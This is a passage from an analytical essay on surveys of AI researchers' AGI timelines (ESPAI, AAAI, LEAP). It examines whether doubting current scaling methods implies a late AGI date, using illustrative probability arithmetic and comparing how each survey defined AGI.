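None of this tests premise 2 directly, because the reanalysis covers only the 2023 survey and so can't show how a pooled date changed over time. A pooled date would very probably have moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since the HLMI and FAOL dates both did. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it would probably have moved later, because the FAOL date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164.

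### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran ESPAI, which Katja Grace leads, for a fourth time in 2024. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

The last phrase suggests that the dates moved earlier again, but AI Impacts' announcement gives no year for HLMI, so readers can't tell whether the new shift is closer to 13 years or to one. Comparing a 2024 date with 2047 would also require knowing how AI Impacts calculated it. The organisation planned to use Adamczewski's software for later surveys, and that software can produce averages or medians, with the two questions pooled or separate. On the 2023 data, the original method and Adamczewski's preferred one gave dates 26 years apart, twice the shift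 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### One large move

Another survey also suggests that forecasts changed little before 2022. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey of AI and machine learning researchers, including some who had also responded in 2016. Its definition of human-level AI was a little easier to meet, requiring machines to do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, within a year of the dates from the ESPAI surveys before and after it.

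Grace and colleagues also mention the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for a similar milestone moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. This is a second large move toward earlier dates, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers in particular because anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus.

What the researchers were reacting to is less clear. Each ESPAI survey asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If a growing sense of acceleration had moved the HLMI date, one might expect the 2023 figure to be the highest. But the question covers whole careers, so a single eventful year would barely affect the answer of someone who had been in the field for twenty years.

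Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues used each answer to calculate how long the rest would take at the same pace. For example, someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would have twenty years to go. The median result was 19 years, not far from the 24 years in the direct forecast. The match may be partly a coincidence, because HLMI requires more than human-level performance in one area. But the projection does not assume that researchers will keep using the same methods. Past progress came from new ideas as well as larger machines, and a respondent could expect both to continue.

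Premise 2 is therefore well supported as a statement about the past, since the combined HLMI forecast of researchers at leading AI venues moved about 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. But "dates are moving earlier" also implies that the shift is continuing. The three surveys with published HLMI dates show only that one large shift, and the date hardly moved in the interval before that. This pattern would also fit researchers revising their views once, after a surprise, and then stopping. The 2024 survey is the first in the series that could show whether they kept revising them.

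## Whether doubting current methods implies a late date

Premise 3 is that someone who doubts current methods should expect AGI to be far off. That follows only if the person also expects new methods to take a long time, which a survey question about scaling doesn't measure.

### Two ways to reach AGI by 2047

A researcher's chance of AGI by a given year has two parts. Scaling may be enough and deliver AGI by then, or scaling may fall short and new methods may deliver it by then. Let s be the chance that scaling is enough, a the chance of AGI by that year if it is, and b the chance of AGI by that year if it isn't. The total is

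P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI. They think AGI by 2047 is 90% likely if scaling is enough and 40% likely if it isn't. Their overall probability of AGI by 2047 is then (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 50%. They could consistently answer in the AAAI survey that scaling is "unlikely" to produce AGI and in ESPAI that AGI has even odds of arriving by 2047.

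These inputs are illustrative, as are those in every calculation below. Neither survey asked for s, a or b.

At least one real forecaster, David Mathers of the Forecasting Research Institute, holds views much like these. When he debated Bouchard in the comments on Bouchard's essay in November 2025, Mathers was "pretty dubious" that any realistic amount of scaling would take current techniques to AGI. He put the median date for AGI at around 2050, about 25 years away.

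The 40% can be consistent with little faith in undiscovered ideas, because "scaling isn't enough" covers everything from a small missing piece to a complete change of approach. If half of the probability that scaling isn't enough belongs to cases where a modest addition would do, with a 70% chance of AGI by 2047, and half to cases that need something fundamentally new, with a 10% chance, the average is 40%. A researcher can therefore be pessimistic about fundamentally new approaches and still give 2047 as a forecast date.

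For premise 3 to hold, b has to be low. With b at 10%, the same researcher's total for 2047 would be only 26%. The premise needs an extra condition:

3\*. Someone who doubts current methods, and thinks that new ones will take a long time, should expect AGI to be far off.

This version is hard to dispute, but the 76% who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey told us only about its first condition.

### Moving the date while the doubt remains

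The same calculation shows how a date can move. Suppose that a year or so earlier, the researcher had given scaling a 10% chance of being enough, and had put the probability of AGI by 2047 at 90% if it was and 30% if it wasn't. The total was then 9% + 27% = 36%. If that probability rose by one percentage point a year after 2047, it would have reached 50% in 2061. The researcher still thinks scaling will probably fail, but the even-odds date has since moved 14 years earlier, to 2047, which is about as far as the ESPAI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

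Most of the change comes from the higher chance given to new methods. Raising that chance from 30% to 40%, with the doubt about scaling unchanged, would have raised the total from 36% to 45%. If the researcher had instead raised only the probability that scaling is enough, from 10% to 20%, the total would have risen to 42%.

A survey combines the forecasts of many people, who may disagree with each other much more than any one of them is uncertain. Suppose 24% of a group trust scaling and on average give AGI a 90% chance by 2047. For the group's average to reach 50%, the other 76% need to average only about 37% ((0.50 − 0.24 × 0.90) / 0.76). A doubter who gives scaling a 10% chance can reach 37% by giving new methods about a 32% chance of producing AGI by 2047.

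The doubters could also be split around that average. If half of them put AGI by 2047 at 5% and the other half at 70%, they would average 37.5%. More than a third of the whole group would then both doubt current methods and expect a late date, as premise 3 implies, and the aggregate date would still be 2047.

The group's date can move because its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind about the need for new methods. Suppose the share who trust scaling grew from 10% to 24%, while their average probability of AGI by 2047 stayed at 90% and the doubters' average stayed at 37%. The aggregate would rise from about 43% to 50%, although three-quarters of the group would still be doubters. But large shifts are hard to produce through membership alone. With the shares at 24% and 76%, a 10-point rise in the doubters' average adds 7.6 points to the aggregate, while the same rise among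 those who trust scaling adds only 2.4.

### Why new methods might come sooner

The arithmetic shows only that someone who doubts current methods could move their date earlier without contradicting themselves, not that they have a reason to. Bouchard thinks they have none, because language models should not have changed the forecast of anyone who believes that AGI needs knowledge that researchers still lack.

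The simplest reply is that far more people and money are now looking for the missing knowledge. Mathers mentions this in the exchange with Bouchard. Some of the effort goes directly into replacing current methods. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones, though Sutton calls it "totally curable".

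Even a moderate speedup in the search would matter. If the chance of finding the missing methods is the same every year, a yearly rate of discovery about 43% higher would raise the chance over a fixed period from 30% to 40%. Doubling the rate that gives 40% would raise the chance to 64%, because the chance of failure would fall from 60% to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). But doubling the money would not necessarily double the rate, because laboratories may duplicate each other's work or spend nearly all the money on scaling.

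AI may also speed up the research. ESPAI respondents gave much earlier dates for the automation of AI researchers in 2023 than in 2022. Among those asked to name the year by which it would reach a given probability, Grace and colleagues found a shift of about 22 years after excluding the most extreme answers, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 35 years. The combined forecast still put the full automation of AI researchers later than HLMI. On that forecast, any help AI gives in reaching HLMI would have to come from systems that assist researchers without replacing them.

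Another ESPAI question asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. This gives little support for an early date, because a loop that starts only at that point mostly concerns what would follow HLMI.

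Bouchard objects to the research argument because an AI able to do research would already need most of the advances required for AGI, so it can't bring those advances forward. This counts against the idea of an automated scientist that arrives early and invents the rest, but less against a system that writes code for experiments or searches through candidate algorithms, since neither job requires everything a researcher can do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI that "starts to build itself… maybe" among the developments it reviews. Wiblin, who presents the review, finds the year's evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with messy real-world work.

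The best reply to Bouchard is that some of the missing knowledge may already have arrived. Suppose AGI needs four further advances, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2047. The chance of getting all four by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one arrives early, the chance of getting the other three is 0.8³, or about 51%. The forecast date should then move earlier, even though researchers have learned nothing about the remaining three and scaling is still not enough.

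Mathers gives neural network learning techniques as a possible example of such an advance. Researchers once doubted that neural networks could learn natural language, and similar techniques now work on images, computer code, games and proteins. These techniques may therefore be a large part of how someone eventually builds a general system, even if each existing system is narrow. Bouchard denies this, describing language models as another narrow kind of AI, like programs that play Go, and says that nobody should have changed their forecast because of them. On that view, a 2018 forecast for a fixed date should, if anything, have become more pessimistic, because time has passed without the breakthroughs.

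The two disagree about what language models have achieved, even though both doubt scaling. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 57% called large-scale modelling a significant step toward AGI, which is closer to Mathers's view.

### What respondents credited for past progress

ESPAI also asked respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, but that all five inputs had contributed substantially.

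The comparison between computing and researchers' hours was uneven, which weakens the apparent support for scaling from people who are supposed to doubt it. For computing, AI Impacts asked about costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, to match its earlier surveys. If the price of computing had fallen to a hundredth of its old level, half that fall on a logarithmic scale would have left it at a tenth, and the same budget would have bought only a tenth as much computing. Halving the number of hours that researchers worked is a much milder change. Grace and colleagues also report far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

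Even a perfectly worded version of the question would not show that respondents thought computing was sufficient. If progress depends on the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, halving either one halves progress. A respondent could then truthfully say that half the progress would have been lost in either case, even though neither input achieves anything without the other. The question was also about the last decade, and whether computing is sufficient depends on whether the remaining progress is of the same kind. Sutton, for example, has argued that ever more computation explains AI's past successes, but he is now looking for a method that language models lack.

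Cheaper computing also lets researchers test more ideas, including doubters' ideas for replacing today's systems. Some of the progress that respondents credited to computing may have come from experiments that it made affordable. If so, a researcher could expect more computing to bring AGI closer without expecting a larger version of an existing model to be AGI.

### The case for a late date

Bouchard's essay makes the fullest case for combining doubt about scaling with a distant date for AGI. It begins with how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, studied human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard assumes that a human professional has practiced for 23 years, a deliberate overestimate, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

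Bouchard argues that more data and computing can't make up the difference, because hardly any recordings exist of many skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation. Other skills keep changing, so a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person will always be behind. Bouchard also points to physical limits, citing a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to improve language models. Using it to gain one more improvement the size of a step between GPT generations would take a million times as much total training computation and about five years of the world's electricity.

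One supporting claim in Bouchard's essay, that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, is out of date. By January 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was discussing AI solutions to Erdős problems, a collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 80,000 Hours review also includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI. The argument about learning speed doesn't depend on the outdated claim, but the argument that these systems barely generalise is weaker without it.

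Most of this is about s and a, the chances that scaling is enough and that it delivers in time. Even if Ord's calculation is right, it doesn't affect b, because a method that learned as efficiently as a person would not need that much electricity. For b, Bouchard argues instead that there is "no particular reason to think the knowledge will be obtained soon". It might come soon or take much longer than a century.

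That is a fair objection to any forecast of a breakthrough in 2029. Formal models of the date have done little to answer it. Grace and colleagues list median years from several models, ranging from 2052 for one based on comparisons with biology to later than 3000 for one based on insights. Forecasts based on people's judgement were mostly much earlier. The people may have known something that the models left out, or they may have been too impressed by recent progress.

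However, not knowing when an idea will arrive is a reason to spread probability over many years, including the next few. It can't by itself justify Bouchard's estimate of well under 1 in 1,000 for AGI before the end of 2032. That estimate also depends on the claim that several separate problems must all be solved first, including generalisation, data efficiency, learning from video and continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends). If these four were independent and each had about an 18% chance of being solved by then, the chance of solving all of them would be about 1 in 1,000. But they are probably not independent, since a system that learned efficiently from little data might well learn better from video too. If a single discovery solved all four, the chance would be 18%, so much of Bouchard's confidence depends on how closely the problems are connected.

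Bouchard does not object to someone who says they have no idea when AGI will come. That person could give a 50% date of 2047 as a rough midpoint between very different possibilities, and it would be hard to accuse them of believing that discoveries follow a schedule.

### When doubt and an early date conflict

Doubts about current methods become harder to reconcile with a forecast as its date gets closer. A researcher might give scaling only a 10% chance of being enough for AGI, yet put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. Scaling can account for at most 10 of those 50 percentage points, even if it is certain to produce AGI by 2030 in the cases where it is enough. The other 40 must come from the 90% of cases where it isn't, so the researcher has to give new methods at least a 44% chance of producing AGI by 2030 in those cases. If scaling might be enough but take until after 2030, that figure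 is higher.

The table shows the lowest probability that different doubters must give to new methods producing AGI by a given date if they are to have even odds of AGI by then. The last two columns convert this into a chance per year, assuming the chance is the same every year. Four years is roughly the time from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and 24 years is the wait in the 2023 ESPAI forecast.

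| Chance that scaling is enough | Least chance of success for new methods | Chance per year over 4 years | Chance per year over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 16% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 44% | 14% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 38% | 11% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 29% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |

To give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, even someone who has ruled out scaling altogether only has to assume that other research has just under a 3% chance of succeeding each year. For a 50% chance within four years, the same person has to assume 16% a year, which is a strong claim about research that hasn't produced the answer yet. Someone with milder doubts about scaling can defend an early date much more easily.

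Development time also matters more for early dates. If a new idea takes two years to develop, the person who gives scaling 10% and expects AGI by 2030 needs the idea by the end of 2028, so the implied yearly chance of finding it rises from 14% to 25%. For the 24-year forecast, the same delay raises that chance only from 2.4% to 2.6%.

Hassabis has defended a combination close to the difficult end of this range. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he said that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. When pressed to choose, he leaned toward the view that scaling up existing ideas would not be enough. But he was sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected LeCun's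 view that they are a dead end. He put AGI five to ten years away.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics, and said that existing systems were nowhere near that. A low standard therefore doesn't explain his date. He also doubted only mildly that scaling would reach AGI. If he gave scaling a 40% chance, his date would depend much less on new methods than the date of someone who gave it 10%.

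His dates then moved earlier. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. He said that the leading laboratories could see what else was needed and were working on it, and that several developments he had thought further off were coming together. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, and *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". For AGI to have even odds of arriving within three years, new methods would need about a 6% chance of succeeding each year if he gives scaling a 40% chance, and about 18% if he gives it 10%.

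Bouchard's objection applies to Hassabis, because a list of missing abilities doesn't show how long it will take to find them. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. The Chinese news story *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that Hassabis sees hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. The story links his new date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads, but its evidence is about funding, drug candidates and more accurate predictions of how molecules bind to proteins. None of that shows that anyone is closer to solving continual learning, and Hunt calls it an open question what technical progress led Hassabis to shorten his estimate.

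## A panel asked about both obstacles and dates

If premise 3 describes how experts think, those who see serious limits in current methods should give later dates for AGI than those who don't. Checking this requires a survey that asks the same people about both limits and dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, comes closest. In spring 2026 its organisers asked panelists when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it by 2040. Their summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), includes the dates but not the answers about obstacles.

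### The panel

LEAP started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The panel also has about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

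The institute sends the panel new questions every month and plans to continue through 2028. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. Because the same people keep answering, the institute can compare what someone wrote about AI's weaknesses in one month with the date they gave in another.

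Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Over the first three waves, disagreement accounted for 51% and uncertainty for 49%. In one example of disagreement, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

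Experts' occupations explain little of this disagreement. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Views about current methods might explain more, which is another reason to want the answers about obstacles.

### The 2050 date and its condition

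Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, if it happened at all. For this question, AGI meant affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

The median expert put the probability at 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

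These years assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so they leave out the 20% chance that it won't. To include it, let p be the probability of agreement before 2100 and C(t) the probability of agreement by year t if it comes before 2100. The overall probability by year t is

U(t) = p × C(t)

For 2050, this is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when C(t) reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which happens between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points gives a date of about 2057.

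| Year | Probability by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute omits the condition from its own heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, mentions the condition for 2050 but not for "a 25% chance by 2039". When the condition is omitted, LEAP's date looks only three years later than ESPAI's 2047. The converted date is about ten years later, although the two surveys defined their milestones and combined their answers differently.

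The conversion is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and a median arrival year of 2050 if it does, so this person's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 30%. The second gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median year of 2070 and a 20% conditional chance by 2050, for an overall 16%. The third gives AGI a 99% chance before 2100, with a conditional median year of 2035 and an 80% conditional chance by 2050, for an overall 79%. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's, so the conversion again gives 40% by 2050. But none of the three members gives that probability, and the median of their overall probabilities is 30%.

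It is also unclear how many people these medians represent. Dilmegani reports 205 experts and 52 superforecasters, a total of 257 respondents. That total is too low if, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8.

A 40% chance of AGI by 2050, if roughly right, is easier to reconcile with doubts about scaling than a 50% chance by 2047. The researcher in the earlier example, who gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough, would have to give new methods only about a 28% chance of producing AGI by 2050, instead of a 40% chance by 2047.

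### Predicting what the panel will say

The Wave 8 question was about what LEAP panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. Similar wording had already caused trouble. In the November 2025 first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to a "rapid" progress scenario. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks.

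The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the progress AI had made. It did not ask for the probability of that scenario. Bouchard pointed out the difference in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, noting that an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

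Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability q. If it happens, the expert expects a share r of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, the expert still expects a share w to choose it. The expert's best guess of the share is then

q × r + (1 − q) × w

Experts with very different beliefs about AI could all answer 23%. If an expert expects every panelist to judge correctly whether progress was rapid, the expert's probability of rapid progress, q, is 23%. If the expert expects 90% of panelists to recognise rapid progress where it happened and 20% to see it where it didn't, q is only about 4%. If those shares are 80% and zero, q is about 29%.

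After Bouchard and another forum writer, titotal, pressed the point, the institute corrected both the report and the launch post. The corrected versions give the result as the average expert's prediction that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show how respondents read the question, and one respondent, Mathers, later said he had misread it.

The institute chose this odd wording because it wants to score panelists' accuracy. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panelists say it was. The drawback is that each answer mixes a panelist's view of AI with their view of the other panelists.

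The Wave 8 question avoided confusing vote shares with probabilities by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree. It also defined AGI, which should leave less room for disagreement than a choice between three broad scenarios. But the answers can still differ from panelists' own dates for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 might think the experts will argue about it for five years, and so answer 2050. Someone else might expect the panel to declare AGI too early. Since LEAP's monthly surveys are due to end in 2028, anyone answering a question that runs to 2100 also had to imagine who would be on the panel decades later.

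The Wave 8 dates also make it harder to read the old 23% as the chance of something like AGI by 2030. The converted medians give only a 20% chance by 2039, even though experts had since come to expect more from AI. The mismatch isn't conclusive, because the rapid scenario only had to be the closest of three, and the 23% is an average, which a few high answers can raise, while the Wave 8 figures are medians.

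### What would enable or block AGI

Wave 8 also included a question about the factors that would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary mentions this question but doesn't report the answers, and refers readers to the LEAP website for further questions and an analysis of panelists' written explanations. The summary therefore provides no evidence for or against premise 3, because it doesn't show how often panelists named limits of current methods or whether those who did gave later dates.

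In a reply under *Introducing LEAP*, one of the organisers explained that the institute had asked panelists in an earlier survey to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. The team then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. The institute could match those lists to the dates the same people gave in Wave 8.

Such a comparison would have to separate panelists who expect an electricity shortage or strict regulation to block AGI until after 2040 from those who see a fault in the methods themselves. Premise 3 is only about the second group. Even a panelist who names a cognitive limitation may expect larger models to overcome it.

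The year in the question might also lead panelists with late dates to name more obstacles, even if doubts about current methods played no part in their choice of date. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 must think something will prevent it before 2040 and so has an obvious reason to name an obstacle, whereas someone who expects it in 2032 has more reason to think about what will make it possible.

The enabling factors might be more revealing. A panelist might doubt that scaling is enough but expect a new learning method to make AGI possible by 2040. If many panelists gave answers like that, premise 3 would be doubtful, but it would look much stronger if most of those who doubted scaling saw no plausible replacement before 2040.

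### How far the same people moved

The dates for AGI in Wave 8 were not updates of earlier ones, despite the title of the institute's summary. The institute repeated a different question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists had first answered it in summer 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times, about two-thirds of the 399 on the panel at launch.

Each panelist divided 100% probability among the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A panelist's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability, so someone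 who splits their forecast evenly between Levels 7 and 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed roughly half of their gap with the experts.

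Most participants changed their forecasts little. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some of those changes are probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer to a difficult question twice. But noise should lower about as many forecasts as it raises, and the averages rose in all three groups.

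The share of experts who thought a technology of the century was the most likely outcome also grew, from 38% to 53%. In the first wave, according to *Introducing LEAP*, experts on average gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least Level 8 and a 32% chance of reaching at least Level 9. The Wave 8 figures add up to 70% and 35%. These averages include people who answered only once, so part of the change may come from who took part. Still, they suggest that experts became more confident that AI would matter as much as electricity, and only slightly more inclined to think it would matter as much as agriculture.

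LEAP's matched results are better evidence than ESPAI's about whether individuals change their minds, because they compare the same panelists' forecasts over time, while each ESPAI date comes from a largely different sample of researchers. They are less direct evidence about AGI, though. A panelist could raise their forecast after seeing how quickly businesses were adopting existing systems, while still thinking that those systems will never amount to AGI. A panelist could also decide that AGI is closer but that laws and slow adoption will limit its effects before 2040.

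The Forecasting Research Institute would have to repeat the Wave 8 date question to show how the same people's AGI dates move, but it covered other subjects first. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on Wave 9, which began eight days after Wave 8 closed, and announces that the following wave would be about AI's benefits.

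## What each survey meant by AGI

Premise 4 includes the claim that the surveys had the same target. Taken literally, this is false, because the targets ranged from solving the problems of one research field to automating every job. The argument depends on whether these differences are large enough, and of the right kind, to explain why researchers doubt scaling while their forecast dates move earlier.

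### The definitions

The sentence that reports the AAAI survey's 76% figure does not define AGI, and news reports defined it in different ways. Landymore described AGI as a general-purpose AI that "matches or surpasses human cognition", while Live Science described it as the point at which machines learn as effectively as people or better. A system that knew everything a good doctor knows but could learn nothing new might meet Landymore's definition for a while, but it would never meet Live Science's.

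The second standard resembles one proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, not by how well it performs. Anyone who defines AGI this way has a reason to call scaling unlikely to work, because training a system on more data does not obviously teach it to learn new tasks from less.

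The rest of the AAAI report gives some hints about what its community expects of AGI. According to The Decoder, the report's criticisms of current systems are that they struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past events. Of the respondents who took the questions on embodied AI, 75% thought embodiment important for the future of AI research, so some may have expected AGI to include physical skill. Respondents did not agree even on the meaning of "reasoning". When asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, 56.9% of those who answered chose multiple steps and 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness. They probably agreed no more closely on the meaning of AGI, unless the survey defined it for them.

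The field had no settled definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed one seven months after the AAAI report came out. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, had contributed to the report's chapter on AGI.

The other surveys had more explicit targets:

| Target | Physical work | How much must machines do? | Cost | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
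| Scaling statement, 2022 NLP survey | Not the subject | Any important problem or application in NLP | No limit, given the computing power and data that could exist this century | Feasibility |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Included | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Included | Every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
| AGI, LEAP | Excluded | At least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of human labour | Must be on sale, but need not be widely used |

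Grace and colleagues allowed one exemption from ESPAI's two definitions, telling respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Otherwise HLMI is about as demanding as a definition based on performance can be, because it would not have arrived if machines could do everything except one task, such as fitting a boiler.

LEAP's definition is looser in some ways and stricter in others. If an hour of a lawyer's work costs $100, a machine can cost up to $500 to run for the same work and still qualify, whereas for HLMI it would have to cost less than $100. But LEAP requires the machine to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than about nine in ten of their colleagues. ESPAI's performance standard is just "better" than human workers, which could mean typical workers or the best ones. LEAP also fixes the comparison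 at 2025 performance, so the standard does not rise if people later become more productive with AI's help.

The word "every" still makes LEAP's definition hard to meet. A system that could do 95% of the tasks in all office jobs but one, and 85% in the last, would not meet it. Panelists forecast this definition, but a Forecasting Research Institute footnote paraphrases it more loosely. The footnote replaces the 90th percentile with "top human performance", and 90% of tasks in every occupation with "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

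### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 ESPAI, forecast dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. That 69-year gap is more than five times the 13-year shift the survey is known for.

Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising because they consider the two goals "quite similar". An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. A forum post, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance*, also notes that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, but that respondents apparently did not read the questions that way.

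Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They say that if the two terms describe the same event, the wording would seem to be the cause. Respondents may instead have thought the events were less closely connected than they look. Grace and colleagues also mention two other differences between the questions that may have mattered.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The effect of leaving this out is easy to estimate. The HLMI forecast reaches 80% in 2110. Suppose people answering the FAOL question had the same forecast in mind, but also allowed a chance d that some disaster would end scientific progress first. Their average for 2110 would be

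0.8 × (1 − d)

which equals 50% when d is 37.5%. The missing instruction could therefore explain nearly the whole gap only if respondents, on average, saw more than a one-in-three chance of a disaster that stopped science for good. It may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The other difference is that the FAOL question followed questions about particular occupations. Respondents had first estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and given a date for it. Having just dated one of the hardest jobs, they could hardly give a much earlier date for all jobs. People who got the HLMI question had no such preparation and might never have thought about the hardest tasks. This would be a reason to take the later FAOL date more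 seriously, since the people who gave it had considered particular cases.

But the hardest jobs cannot be the whole explanation. The combined forecast also put the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI, although HLMI already includes every task an AI researcher does. The word "occupation" may have made respondents think of whole people with colleagues and responsibilities, or of employers who would be slow to replace them. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", but that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", the reading that the instructions were meant to rule out. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

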